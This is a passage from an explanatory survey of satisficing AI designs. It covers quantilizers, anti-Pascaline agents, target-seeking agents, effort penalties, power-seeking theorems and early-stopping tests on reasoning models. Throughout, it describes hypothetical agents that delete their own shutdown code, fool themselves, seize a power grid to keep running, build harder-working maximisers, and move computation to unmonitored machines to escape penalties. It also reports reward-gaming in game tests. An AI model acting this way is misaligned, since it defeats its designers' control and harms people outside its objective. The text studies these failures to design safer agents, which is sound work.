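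The bigger danger is that the agent's calculation leaves out what other people lose. Suppose each check also takes electricity from a nearby town, so that the residents lose 1,000 units, and the agent's designers forgot to include this. If the agent counted the town's loss, it would stop after three checks. Instead it performs six, and the last three bring it an expected gain of about 500 units while the town loses 3,000.

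The agent will also favour whichever method shifts the most cost onto the town. It would switch to a check that costs it 0.1 units and the town 10,000. Soares quotes Stuart Russell's warning that an optimising system will often push whatever its objective leaves out to extreme values. Soares also notes that the broom's objective omits other things its owner cares about, such as the state of the floor the water runs over.

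Some people argue that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources so easily that the cost would hardly matter to it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this argument depends on an assumption about the agent's desires. An agent that strongly disliked using electricity would find checks costly however clever it was. This is a fair reply to the claim that endless checking is inevitable, but it offers little reassurance about an agent whose desires we don't know, since it may not care about the things we want it to spare.

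### Whether other goals would hold it back

Most people who paint a car don't spend the rest of their lives inspecting it, partly because they have other things to do. Similarly, Thorstad (2024) writes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. So showing that an agent would benefit from more resources doesn't show that it would take them regardless of what else it values.

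Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an AI with more goals is less likely to stop. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare a person's desire for oxygen, which is easy to satisfy, with a desire to improve the world, which isn't. Someone with both will never run out of things to do. Likewise, if an AI has many goals and there is even one it can never be certain of having achieved, it will want to spend whatever resources are left on that one. Even an AI that only wanted to paint a car red could go on making sure the car was red, and build defences to stop anyone painting it blue.

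The two sides describe different kinds of goal. An agent that wants a pink car, a full cauldron and a million paperclips has three things to check and no reason to spare the town. Caring about the residents would give it a reason, but only if it cared enough. If it counted a loss of 1,000 units to the town as a loss of only 0.01, it would still perform all six checks.

Whether the agent stops therefore depends on whether any of its goals give it a reason to avoid the damage that checking would do. Thorstad thinks people who predict catastrophe need to argue that an AI would be so indifferent to others, not just assume it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers don't know how to reliably give an AI any particular goal.

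Goals that are easy to satisfy may be less dangerous than the paperclip story or the red car suggests. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares them to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person. On this view, the danger arises when the AI's best way to satisfy its preferences is to escape its developers' control.

### Three meanings of "satisficing"

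Another obvious remedy is to build a satisficer. But people who discuss artificial agents use the word for at least three different rules. If N is the number of paperclips and the agent's level is 9, it might:

- maximise a capped utility, which means maximising the expected value of N but counting anything above 9 as 9;
- accept any plan for which the expected value of N is at least 9;
- maximise the probability that N is at least 9.

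A reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) shows how much the choice matters. In the comment's example, an agent can take 9 paperclips for certain or a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise none. The gamble produces 10 paperclips on average.

| Rule | Sure 9 paperclips | The gamble | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
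| Maximise expected paperclips | 9 | 10 | The gamble |
| Maximise utility capped at 9 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | The sure 9 |
| Accept an expected value of at least 9 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Either |
| Maximise the chance of at least 9 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | The sure 9 |

The capped agent and the one that maximises its chance of reaching 9 agree here, but they choose differently when 9 is hard to get. If the choice is between 8 paperclips for certain and a gamble with an even chance of 9 or none, the capped agent takes the 8, because the gamble is worth only 4.5 to it. The other agent takes the gamble, because 8 paperclips are worth no more to it than none.

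Both agents are still maximisers. They refuse absurd gambles, but if checking has no downside, they will check their paperclips forever, because each check makes it slightly more likely that they really have 9.

Only the agent that accepts any good enough expected value can stop. In Armstrong's example, it can stop once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten paperclips, because the expected number is then 0.9 × 10 = 9. The weakness of this rule is that a tiny chance of an enormous number of paperclips can satisfy the agent just as well as a nearly certain nine, so Pascal's mugger could satisfy it by promising enough paperclips.

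Simon's 1955 test, that every possible outcome must be satisfactory, differs from all three. An agent using it takes the sure 9 and rejects the gamble. But if the agent never gives failure a probability of exactly zero, no real plan would pass the test unless the agent first applied something like a discounting threshold.

### A satisficer that becomes a maximiser

Armstrong's post is about the second rule, which accepts any plan with a high enough expected utility. He argues that if such an agent can rewrite itself, it has a very easy way to reach its level, which is to become a maximiser. With U for utility and E for expected value, his claim is that

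E(U, if an agent maximising U exists) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisficing U exists).

A satisficer's decisions can at best match a maximiser's in expected utility, though Armstrong allows an exception for cases where others punish the agent for being a maximiser. So if the satisficer has a plan that reaches its target expected utility, a maximiser that takes over the plan will reach it too. When the plan is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be easier than carrying out the plan.

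This argument doesn't show that satisficers generally want to become maximisers, as the post's title says they do. Readers objected that a satisficer that already expects to reach its level has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would satisfy the agent, while staying the same might not. His reply doesn't answer the objection for an agent that is already doing well enough. But the argument still gives designers reason to worry, because the satisficing rule doesn't forbid the change.

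Arbital describes this using the concept of reflective stability. A design is reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace itself with a different one. A satisficer lacks this property because it approves of other ways of choosing, including maximising, as well as its own.

Instead of rewriting itself, the agent could also build another agent that works harder. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a lazy person who gets the chance to create a servant that will work much harder than they do, which someone who hates effort might find very attractive. The argument is more convincing for some tasks than for others. It is hard to see how building a superintelligence could take less effort than painting a car, but if the task is to cure cancer, building a better researcher might well be the easiest way to start.

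A designer could try adding a line of code that shuts the agent down once its estimated chance of success passes 95 per cent. The agent wouldn't need to be certain that its estimate was right, because the code only compares two numbers. This should work for an agent that can't change its own code. But if the rest of the program maximises the chance of success, an agent that can edit itself has a reason to delete the line, since shutting down at 95 per cent would prevent it from trying to reach 96.

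The designer could instead give the agent the goal of being 95 per cent confident, but the agent could then succeed by fooling itself. Armstrong found a similar problem when he tried to design an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below a set level. Once such an agent reached that level, it would blind itself or switch itself off so that no bad news could arrive.

### The game show

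A reader called BruceyB gave Armstrong an example in which the satisficer has to change. Sally the Satisficer wants an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. She is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she turns them down.

Sally knows that if she wins the toss, she will accept the 9, because 9 is good enough. Her expected result is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her level. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and take the 10, for an expected result of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Becoming a maximiser before the toss would bring Sally's expected result up to her level, so she rewrites herself as one.

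Another reader replied that this depends on the definition of a satisficer. If Sally's utility is capped at 9, then 10 paperclips are worth no more to her than 9. Her expected utility is 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself, so she has no reason to do it. Nor does she if she maximises her chance of getting at least 9, which is one half either way. Armstrong accepted that his argument doesn't apply to capped agents, but pointed out that they are already maximisers. He thought the remaining disagreement was only about words. The difference still matters to a designer, because the capped agent would check its paperclips endlessly, while the original Sally might stop.

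Even the original Sally doesn't need to become a maximiser. She could raise her level to 10 and so refuse the first prize. Or she could decide before the toss to refuse it and stick to that decision, the same resolute choice that worked for the searcher with 100,000 steps. Armstrong replied that a satisficer that plans ahead like this will often behave like a maximiser anyway. That is true when only the best plan reaches the level, as on the game show, but when several plans reach it, the agent can choose any of them.

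### Too many acceptable plans

Having several acceptable plans is itself a problem, and in 2015 Armstrong came to think it the more serious one. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and do nothing else, or it could first send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Both plans are good enough, and the rule doesn't distinguish between them. Nor does it define the minimum required, although we tend to assume that a satisficer will do only that.

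Simon's house seller didn't have this difficulty, because buyers arrived in an order the seller didn't control. An artificial agent usually has to come up with its own options, so what it does depends on the order in which it thinks of them. If it starts with short, ordinary plans, it will probably press the button and stop. If it picks at random from every plan that would work, the result depends on how many of those plans are harmful, which is disputed.

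Requiring a certain probability of success instead of an expected number of paperclips doesn't solve the problem. An example on Arbital is an agent that may carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance also qualifies, even if it consumes the planet. In Danaher's account for the IEET, Bostrom likewise says that an AI told to be 95 per cent sure of success might not choose a method that people would find natural. Danaher doesn't know what to make of this, because the agent is so unlike anything we know that it is hard to tell which outlandish possibilities to take seriously.

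The designer could tell the agent to choose the acceptable plan that takes the least time or effort. But then the agent is again a maximiser, of speed or idleness, and may go back to building the hard-working servant.

### Deadlines and repeating goals

A time limit looks more promising. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests that an agent with a short time horizon would have less reason to invest in infrastructure or in its own intelligence. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If it stopped to develop new technology or hoard resources, you would wait longer for your milk, so doing either would be irrational.

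Gallow is right about the trip to the shop, but the agent may still misbehave after it gets back. There is a tiny chance that it only imagined delivering the milk. If so, the milk is still missing, and the goal of delivering it "as soon as possible" requires the agent to bring it now. With no other goals and nothing to lose by checking, the agent has a reason to make sure the milk is there.

The goal "bring the milk within the next ten minutes" is better in this respect. After ten minutes the agent has either succeeded or failed, and further checking can't change the outcome. A deadline also limits how much the agent can do beforehand, although a very fast machine may be able to do a lot in ten minutes.

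The agent may still assign a one-in-a-billion chance to its clock being fast and the ten minutes not being up. If so, checks that carry no penalty are worth making again. A very small penalty for checking would stop this, as it did with the paperclips. A deadline also gives the agent no reason to clean up afterwards, so robots it built in the ninth minute to guard the milk may still be running in the eleventh.

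Repeating goals also discourage excessive checking, because extreme measures to verify one batch can endanger the next. Suppose the agent has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year, and it has recounted this year's batch until the chance of a mistake is one in a trillion. It could lower that chance further by taking over the power grid, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that people would fight back and close the factory, which would ruin next year's batch. That risk is a million times larger than the risk of a mistake in this year's batch, so the agent leaves the grid alone.

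But an agent whose goal covers future years has a reason to protect future production. Suppose it expects to run for 100 years, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will close the factory for good. On average, it would lose nearly five years of production. If taking over the grid would remove that danger, with the same one-in-a-million chance of failure, the average loss would fall to about an hour. The agent would therefore seize the grid to keep the factory open, even though it wouldn't do so to recount its paperclips.

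## Agent designs intended to stop at good enough

Capping an agent's goal or giving it a deadline changes what the agent is trying to achieve, but the agent can still pursue the new goal by any means that works. Several researchers have instead tried changing how the agent chooses its actions.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the best-known of these designs, the quantilizer, in 2015. It starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation, each with its usual probability. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. If q is 1, the agent imitates the person. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited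 to actions the person might take.

This procedure makes each action it keeps at most 1/q times as likely as before. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, states that the expected harm from using a quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times that from following the trusted distribution. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing an action that causes a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most 100 times higher, or one in 10,000. A maximiser would be certain to cause the disaster if a disastrous action had the highest expected utility.

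The designers don't need to know which actions are disastrous, and a simple search is enough. An agent that draws 100 actions from the trusted distribution and takes the best has much the same protection, because it can only choose a disastrous action if one is among the 100, which is at most 100 times as likely as drawing one in a single try. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

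The limit on harm can also help designers choose q. Suppose human actions' scores on the agent's goal are spread evenly between 0 and 100, but the goal leaves out harms that average 1 point per human action. The top fraction q of actions has an average score of 100 − 50q, and its hidden harm averages at most 1/q points.

| q | Average score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
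| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7.1 | 85.9 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |

An agent gets the best guarantee by choosing among roughly the top 14 per cent. A more selective agent gains a few points of visible score but risks losing far more through hidden harm.

### When the guarantee holds

The guarantee assumes that whatever the designers left out of the goal can make an action much worse than it looks, but not much better. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines cases without this assumption. If the omitted part could make an action enormously better but only slightly worse, either maximising or imitating gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If it could make an action enormously better or enormously worse, only imitation has any guarantee.

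Suppose half of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of a million and the other half have an equally large hidden harm. For someone who imitates the person, these effects cancel out on average. A quantilizer might pick only from the harmful half, because the visible score doesn't distinguish between the two. This could easily happen with actions that have large and unpredictable long-term effects. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore considers imitation the safer model for a fully general, autonomous agent, and leaves open whether any important real task meets the conditions for quantilizing.

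Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games. In each one, the agent received a score that didn't quite match what the designer wanted:

- In Mountain Car, the agent had to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right. The maximiser parked on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot had to move forward without falling but earned points for leaning forward. The maximiser leaned until it fell over.
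- In Video Pinball, the agent had to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the game rewards. The maximiser trapped the ball.

Judged by what the designer wanted, quantilizers trained on recordings of people playing did better than the maximiser in all three games. But a quantilizer clearly beat an agent that imitated all the recordings only in Hopper, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than that agent in the other two games. The theory gives the quantilizer a guarantee only in Pinball.

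These agents were only approximate quantilizers, because each learned from a limited set of recordings, and a small q left few of them to learn from. The top 1 per cent of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games, compared with 38 for Hopper. The tests show that staying close to human play prevents some absurd behaviour, but with so few recordings they are only weak evidence that quantilizing is better than plain imitation.

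Developers already use a related method to train chatbots. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. But the usual penalty measures the average change, which a rare action barely affects. If a model raises the probability of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in 100, and otherwise keeps its original behaviour, the change is only about 0.08 on this measure. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 scores 4.6, yet it could raise the probability of that action to at most one in 10,000.

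### What repeated decisions do to the bound

The limit of one in 10,000 applies to a single decision. If a quantilizer makes 10,000 decisions and reaches the limit each time, it has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. A person making the same decisions has a 1 per cent chance. The guarantee still holds, because the expected number of disasters is only 100 times the person's, but an increase from 0.01 to 1 is not reassuring.

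The guarantee fails when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster requires one particular action today and another tomorrow, and a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking each, or one in a million of taking both. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make each action 100 times as likely, or 1 in 10. Its chance of taking both can then be as high as 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the person's. If the disaster requires three such actions, the factor can be a million.

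The designers could restore the original limit by having the agent quantilize once, over complete plans for all its future decisions. But this makes the agent much less useful. Suppose it has 100 separate decisions to make, and human actions score anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, so a person averages 0.5. An agent that picks from the top 1 per cent of actions each time averages 0.995 per decision. One that picks from the top 1 per cent of complete plans averages only about 0.58, because even plans in the top 1 per cent contain many mediocre actions.

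Quantilizers are less likely than satisficers to hand the task to a maximiser. MIRI explains that building a maximiser may be an excellent way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would respond to a task by building an unrestricted maximiser only once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 based on their actions will do so at most once in ten million. The protection depends on whose actions the designers trust, and would be much weaker if the distribution were based on AI developers, who build powerful optimising systems for a living.

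### The anti-Pascaline agent

Stuart Armstrong's *Anti-Pascaline agent* deals directly with tiny probabilities. The designers choose a small number ε, and the agent considers plans that each cover every decision it will ever make. For each plan, it finds the level of utility that the plan has only a chance ε of reaching or exceeding, and counts anything higher as equal to that level. It treats the worst outcomes the same way, then chooses the plan with the highest expected value. From then on it acts as an ordinary maximiser of the capped utility. The cap is a form of the tail discounting described earlier.

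If ε is one in a million, a mugger's one-in-a-trillion promise can't affect the agent's choice, however large the promised reward. The rule also gives the agent a point to stop checking. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. Once a plan's chance of failure is below ε, the agent ignores that chance and values the plan at 1. For the paperclip agent, each check divides the chance of error by ten, and six checks reduce it to one in two million. The agent values a plan with sixty checks no more highly, so it prefers six if each check has even a slight downside.

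The agent has to choose a complete plan because small chances can add up or shrink over a series of decisions. Armstrong shows this with an agent that sets ε for a short-sighted assistant, which judges each decision separately. The assistant may be able to buy tickets that cost almost nothing and might pay 1. In the table, ε is 1 per cent for both the agent and the assistant.

| What the assistant may be offered | Best complete plan | What the assistant does | What the agent should do to the assistant's ε |
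|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket with a 0.75% chance | Refuse | Refuses | Leave it |
| One ticket with a 1.5% chance | Buy | Buys | Leave it |
| Two tickets, each with a 0.75% chance | Buy both | Refuses both | Lower it below 0.75% |
| A 50% chance of being offered a ticket with a 1.5% chance | Refuse | Buys if offered | Raise it above 1.5% |

The two tickets together have about a 1.5 per cent chance of paying, so a complete plan should include both. In the last case, the overall chance of winning is only 0.75 per cent when the agent makes its plan.

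An agent that chooses once would also complete the 100,000-step search on which an ordinary threshold fails, because it never reapplies the threshold to the remaining steps.

But no real agent can compare every possible plan for its whole future. It has to split that future into smaller decisions, which makes it resemble the short-sighted assistant. Armstrong expects a bounded version to be unstable, meaning that it would want to change its own rule. As the table shows, the change could go in either direction. A reader of the post gave the example of a self-driving car that ignores risks below 1 in 10,000. If the risk of each overtaking manoeuvre is just under that limit, the car will probably crash within a few years.

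Another reader suggested that the agent could escape the cut-off by setting up an insurance company to buy small chances from its assistants. If 10,000 assistants each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1, each ignores its own chance, but the company can expect about ten wins. This would work, but it would only restore value that the best complete plan would have included anyway. A single mugger's promise would still be too unlikely to matter.

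A further objection is that utility is supposed to express how much the agent's owner cares about each outcome. With ε at 1 per cent, the agent refuses to give up 1 unit of utility for a 0.5 per cent chance of 400, which is worth 2 in expectation. The reader argued that anyone who approves of this refusal doesn't value the prize at 400 and should write down a different utility function. Armstrong replied that people are fairly sure of their values in everyday situations but much less sure in extreme ones, and that a cap based on probability is less arbitrary than a fixed limit on value. His reply is reasonable for someone who is unsure how to value a vast reward, but weaker for someone who knows exactly what is at stake, such as a specific number of lives.

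The cap doesn't stop the agent from causing harm while pursuing its goal. If two plans each have less than an ε chance of failing, the agent rates them equally, even if one seizes the power grid and the other just makes a paperclip. It then chooses between them using only the tie-breaker.

### Agents that aim for a target

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his collaborators have tried to remove the preference for more. Their agents receive a target for the average result and must meet it exactly. An ordinary satisficer that needs at least ten apples may harvest a million, but one of these agents must average ten.

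An agent with an accurate model of the world can always meet a target on average if the target lies between the lowest and highest averages it could achieve. The crudest way is to choose randomly, with suitable probabilities, between the plan that does as much as possible and the plan that does as little as possible. A heating system that worked this way with a target of 20°C might heat the house to 40°C half the time and let it fall to freezing the other half. To avoid such extremes, the agent has to meet the target through moderate steps.

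Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, uses a two-step example to show how the agent should pass its target from one step to the next. The agent wants to earn 10 on average. Its first action earns either 15 or 1, with equal probability. Suppose it can earn nothing more after the 15, and anything from 0 to 9 more after the 1.

The obvious method, subtracting what the agent has already earned from the target of 10, gives an average well above the target here. After earning 1, the agent needs another 9 and gets them, for a total of 10. After earning 15, it needs −5, which is impossible, so its total stays at 15. The average is therefore (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5.

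The alternative is for the agent to keep its target at the same relative position within the range it can still reach. Before it knows the result of its first action, the agent calculates that its average could be anything from (15 + 1)/2 = 8 to (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5. The target of 10 lies 4/9 of the way up that range, because (10 − 8)/(12.5 − 8) = 4/9. After earning 1, the agent can earn up to 9 more, so it aims for 4/9 of 9, which is 4, and finishes with 5. After earning 15, it finishes with 15. The average is (15 + 5)/2 = 10, as required.

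Many different plans usually meet such a target, so the designers can add other criteria, such as a preference for ordinary or reversible actions. These criteria have to cover later steps as well as the next one. Suppose an agent needs 12 apples by Friday and can pick four a day. If it always prefers an easy day, it will rest until Wednesday and then have to pick as fast as it can. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to several targets at once, so the designers could also specify how much energy or money the agent should use.

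### Tests of agents with targets

Dumas tested this approach with agents that have to learn about their environment by trial and error. The tasks were a repeated choice among options with random payoffs, a simple boat race, and a search for the exit from an empty room.

The first version had no overall target. At every step, it aimed for a fixed fraction of the way between the worst and best action. This controlled the final result poorly. In one two-step example with a best possible result of 20, an agent that aims halfway at each step earns 5 on average instead of 10. The relationship between the fraction and the final result was different in each environment, so a designer couldn't tell in advance which fraction to choose.

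Agents that passed on the target's relative position were unstable. They needed accurate estimates of how much each action would earn, while a maximiser only needs to know which action is best. Suppose the true values of two actions are 10 and 6, but early in training the agent estimates them at 5 and 3. A maximiser still chooses correctly. An agent with a target of 4 chooses each action half the time, because its estimates average 4, but it earns 8 on average, twice its target.

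*Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, an online account of the same project, describes similar behavior in training. Agents began each round of the repeated-choice task with the highest-paying actions and so overshot their target. Later in training, they learned to avoid rewards near the end of the round to bring the total back down. The simpler method of subtracting past earnings has no guarantee, but it was more stable because the agent could often correct an early mistake.

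Training the agent's upper and lower estimates separately helped. After a million steps of training, the relative-position method did as well as subtraction in the repeated choice and the boat race, but results in the empty room were still poor. Dumas concluded that these agents weren't yet stable enough to replace maximisers.

More recent work on targets mostly has a different purpose. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, describe an agent that explores more or less depending on how close it is to its aspiration level. They want to make exploration and learning more efficient, and they tested the method on movement and navigation tasks. *Adaptive, Satisficing Exploration* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, uses good-enough behaviour as a step towards the best possible behaviour. Both address when an agent should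 stop exploring, but an agent that explores less can still do harm with what it has learned.

An exact target for the probability of success can also require an agent to avoid succeeding too often. Suppose the designers ask for exactly 95 per cent, and the agent can either do nothing or follow a plan that works 99 per cent of the time. To bring the average down to 95 per cent, it must choose to do nothing about 4 per cent of the time. A target range of 95 to 100 per cent avoids this, but it lets the agent pursue the highest probability it can get, as an ordinary satisficer may.

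### Charging the agent for effort

A designer could also subtract a penalty from the agent's utility for the computation it uses. The agent then stops searching for plans when it expects the gain from more searching to be smaller than the added penalty, just as a house seller who pays for each new offer eventually stops waiting for a better one. A larger penalty makes the agent settle for a worse plan.

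This stopping point adjusts to the difficulty of the task, unlike a fixed level. When more thought would bring little improvement, the agent's best choice may even be to switch itself off. But the designers have to measure the agent's thinking correctly. If they count only the computation on its own machine, it can avoid the penalty for thinking by sending the work to another machine. If they count all the thinking that results from its actions, they may penalize it for the time people spend reading its answers.

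A flawed penalty for thinking might still offer some protection, because an agent that stops at the first good enough plan spends little time looking for loopholes. Suppose 1 per cent of the acceptable plans it might find involve moving its thinking to an uncounted machine. The agent then has a 1 per cent chance of choosing such a plan in any one decision, but a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 decisions. Once it can think without penalty, it has no reason to stop early again.

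A penalty on deliberation also measures the wrong thing if the designers are mainly worried about harm, because a careless plan can take much less thought than a safer one.

### Why satisficers may also seek power

Some researchers argue that, for many different goals, an agent would try to stay in operation and gain resources, since both are useful for almost anything. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that this kind of tendency doesn't depend on maximising.

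Their simplest example is a version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings. Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best ending in two of the six possible orders, so a maximiser stays alive in the other four.

A satisficer that picks at random among the endings worth at least 5 always survives in the two cases where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are acceptable, so it has an even chance of surviving. Settling for less than the best weakens the tendency to survive but doesn't remove it.

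The general theorem applies to any decision rule that designers can "retarget" by rearranging its goals or other settings. If each setting that makes the agent choose from a small set of outcomes has n rearrangements that make it choose from a larger set, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli say an agent seeks power when it keeps many outcomes available, as Pac-Man does by staying alive.

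The theorem counts possible settings, but developers don't choose settings at random, so it doesn't show how likely a trained agent is to seek power. The count also includes rules that pursue no goal, such as picking an ending at random, which would let Pac-Man survive two times in three. Having more options also isn't necessarily dangerous. By the same reasoning, a player of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* who can begin with any of five moves will tend not to begin with "down", because there are four alternatives.

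The result also depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable options. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes quantilizers in this framework, but gives them a starting distribution in which every outcome is equally likely. Suppose a quantilizer starts from human behaviour instead, and people attempt to seize power once in a million decisions. With q = 0.01, the agent does so at most once in 10,000 decisions, whatever goal its designers give it. Turner and Tadepalli's result is therefore good reason to worry about a satisficer that picks freely among all acceptable plans, but much less reason to worry about one that picks from a trusted set.

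### What a complete design would need

The failures of these designs suggest six requirements for an agent that stops at good enough. It needs a target, so that more isn't always better, and a confidence level at which it can stop checking. It needs a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, because some of them are harmful, and a penalty for further effort, so that it stops even when nothing else would stop it. It also needs a limit on delegation. Finally, it needs reflective stability, because otherwise it may build or become an agent that lacks the other five.

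| Requirement | Quantilizer | Anti-Pascaline agent | Agent with a target | Agent with an effort charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | No, it prefers higher utility | Only if the goal includes one | Yes | No, but it accepts less when searching costs more |
| Confidence level | No | Yes, 1 − ε for a goal that either succeeds or fails | Only if the target is a probability of success | Indirectly, through the size of the charge |
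| Choice among acceptable plans | Random, weighted by the trusted distribution | Only a tie-breaker | Left to additional criteria | Takes the first plan that isn't worth improving |
| Cost for further effort | No | Only as a tie-breaker | No | Yes |
| Limit on delegation | Yes, if delegation is rare in the trusted distribution | No | No | Only if the charge covers work done elsewhere |
| Reflective stability | Partly, for the same reason | Only for an agent that can compare all plans | Not shown | No, if it can escape the charge |

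No design meets all six, but designers could combine them. For example, an agent could draw plans at random from the ones people might try and, like Simon's house seller, take the first acceptable one, in this case a plan it thinks has at least a 95 per cent chance of success. If one plan in five passes this test, the agent examines five on average, and it is at most five times as likely as a person to choose any given plan. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster therefore rises to at most five in a million. The same limit applies to plans that pass only because the agent has misjudged them, and to plans to build a maximiser.

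The combined design still has the quantilizer's problem with repeated decisions. It is also safest on tasks that people already know how to do well, where it is least needed. If people already know several good ways to paint a car, the agent can choose one without becoming much more dangerous than they are. But if only one in a million of the plans people might try would cure a disease, the agent has to reject about a million plans before it accepts one, and the limit on its chance of disaster rises from one in a million to 100%.

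## Tests of when AI models stop thinking and acting

Today's language models follow none of these designs. Their stopping behavior comes from training, so researchers need experiments to find out when a model stops and whether it stopped at a good time.

Much of this work concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. A chain can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token takes time and money. Early exit means ending the chain before the model would end it on its own. Experiments on early exit use openly available models because researchers need to be able to interrupt the chain. Most of these models are small.

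### Cutting a chain of thought

Researchers test what a model would have answered earlier by cutting its finished chain of thought short, adding the marker that normally ends the thinking and asking for the answer. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 963 questions in maths, science and programming, using gpt-oss-20b, two versions of Qwen3 and three of DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Each model wrote 16 chains for every question. The researchers cut each chain about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times at each cut. The share of correct answers estimated the model's chance of being right if it stopped there.

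On average, 64.3 per cent of thinking tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9.03 percentage points below that peak. Most of the later steps did not change accuracy.

The 9-point drop is probably too large, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high by chance. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of being right at each of 20 cuts, so that more thinking neither helps nor harms. With 16 answers at each cut, the best cut would look about 73 per cent accurate by luck alone, and the chain would seem to lose 23 points by its end. Guan and colleagues found signs of this in their own data. The measured drop was 11.07 points with four answers per cut, and it shrank steadily as they used more.

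Luck matters less when a model is nearly always right. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems that these models usually solve, the drop was only 1.83 points, although 78.8 per cent of the tokens came after the peak. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the drop was 16.98 points. Some of that larger drop may be real, but the models got about a third of these questions wrong, so luck could have raised the peak much more.

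Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to remove the effect of luck. They cut reasoning chains at random points, compared earlier cuts with later ones and subtracted the drops that chance would produce. An average drop of about 1.2 points remained. This figure covers all pairs of cuts, so it isn't directly comparable with a drop from the peak, but it confirms that more thinking sometimes makes an answer worse.

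### The answer now and the answer later

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) distinguishes two probabilities at any point in a chain. The *commitment* is the chance that the model would be correct if it stopped and answered now, and the *verdict* is the chance that its eventual answer will be correct. Stopping improves accuracy only when the commitment is larger than the verdict.

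Suppose two chains both have a verdict of 50 per cent, but the first has a commitment of 75 per cent and the second 25 per cent. Stopping now gains 25 points on the first and loses 25 on the second. A method that predicts only whether a chain will end correctly gives both the same prediction, so it can't show which one to stop. Waiting for the prediction to fall doesn't help either, because an accurate forecast of the final answer already includes the expected effect of the remaining thinking. On average its next change is zero, whether the thinking helps or harms.

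When tokens have a cost, the model should continue only if the verdict exceeds the commitment by more than the expected cost of the remaining tokens. This again applies the value of computation. With a commitment of 90 per cent and a verdict of 92 per cent, continuing is worth 0.02 of a correct answer. If the remaining tokens cost the equivalent of 0.03 of a correct answer, the model should stop, even though continuing would make it slightly more accurate.

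Zhou and colleagues took 379 points where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model, already had the right answer to a MATH-500 problem, and let it continue four times from each. The model lost the right answer in 3.6 per cent of the continuations. It kept the right answer every time at 348 of the points, and most of the losses came from a few problems where further reasoning repeatedly led it away from the right answer.

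The researchers could pick these points only because they had the answer key. Without one, a stopping rule would also cut off chains that would have gone on to correct a wrong answer.

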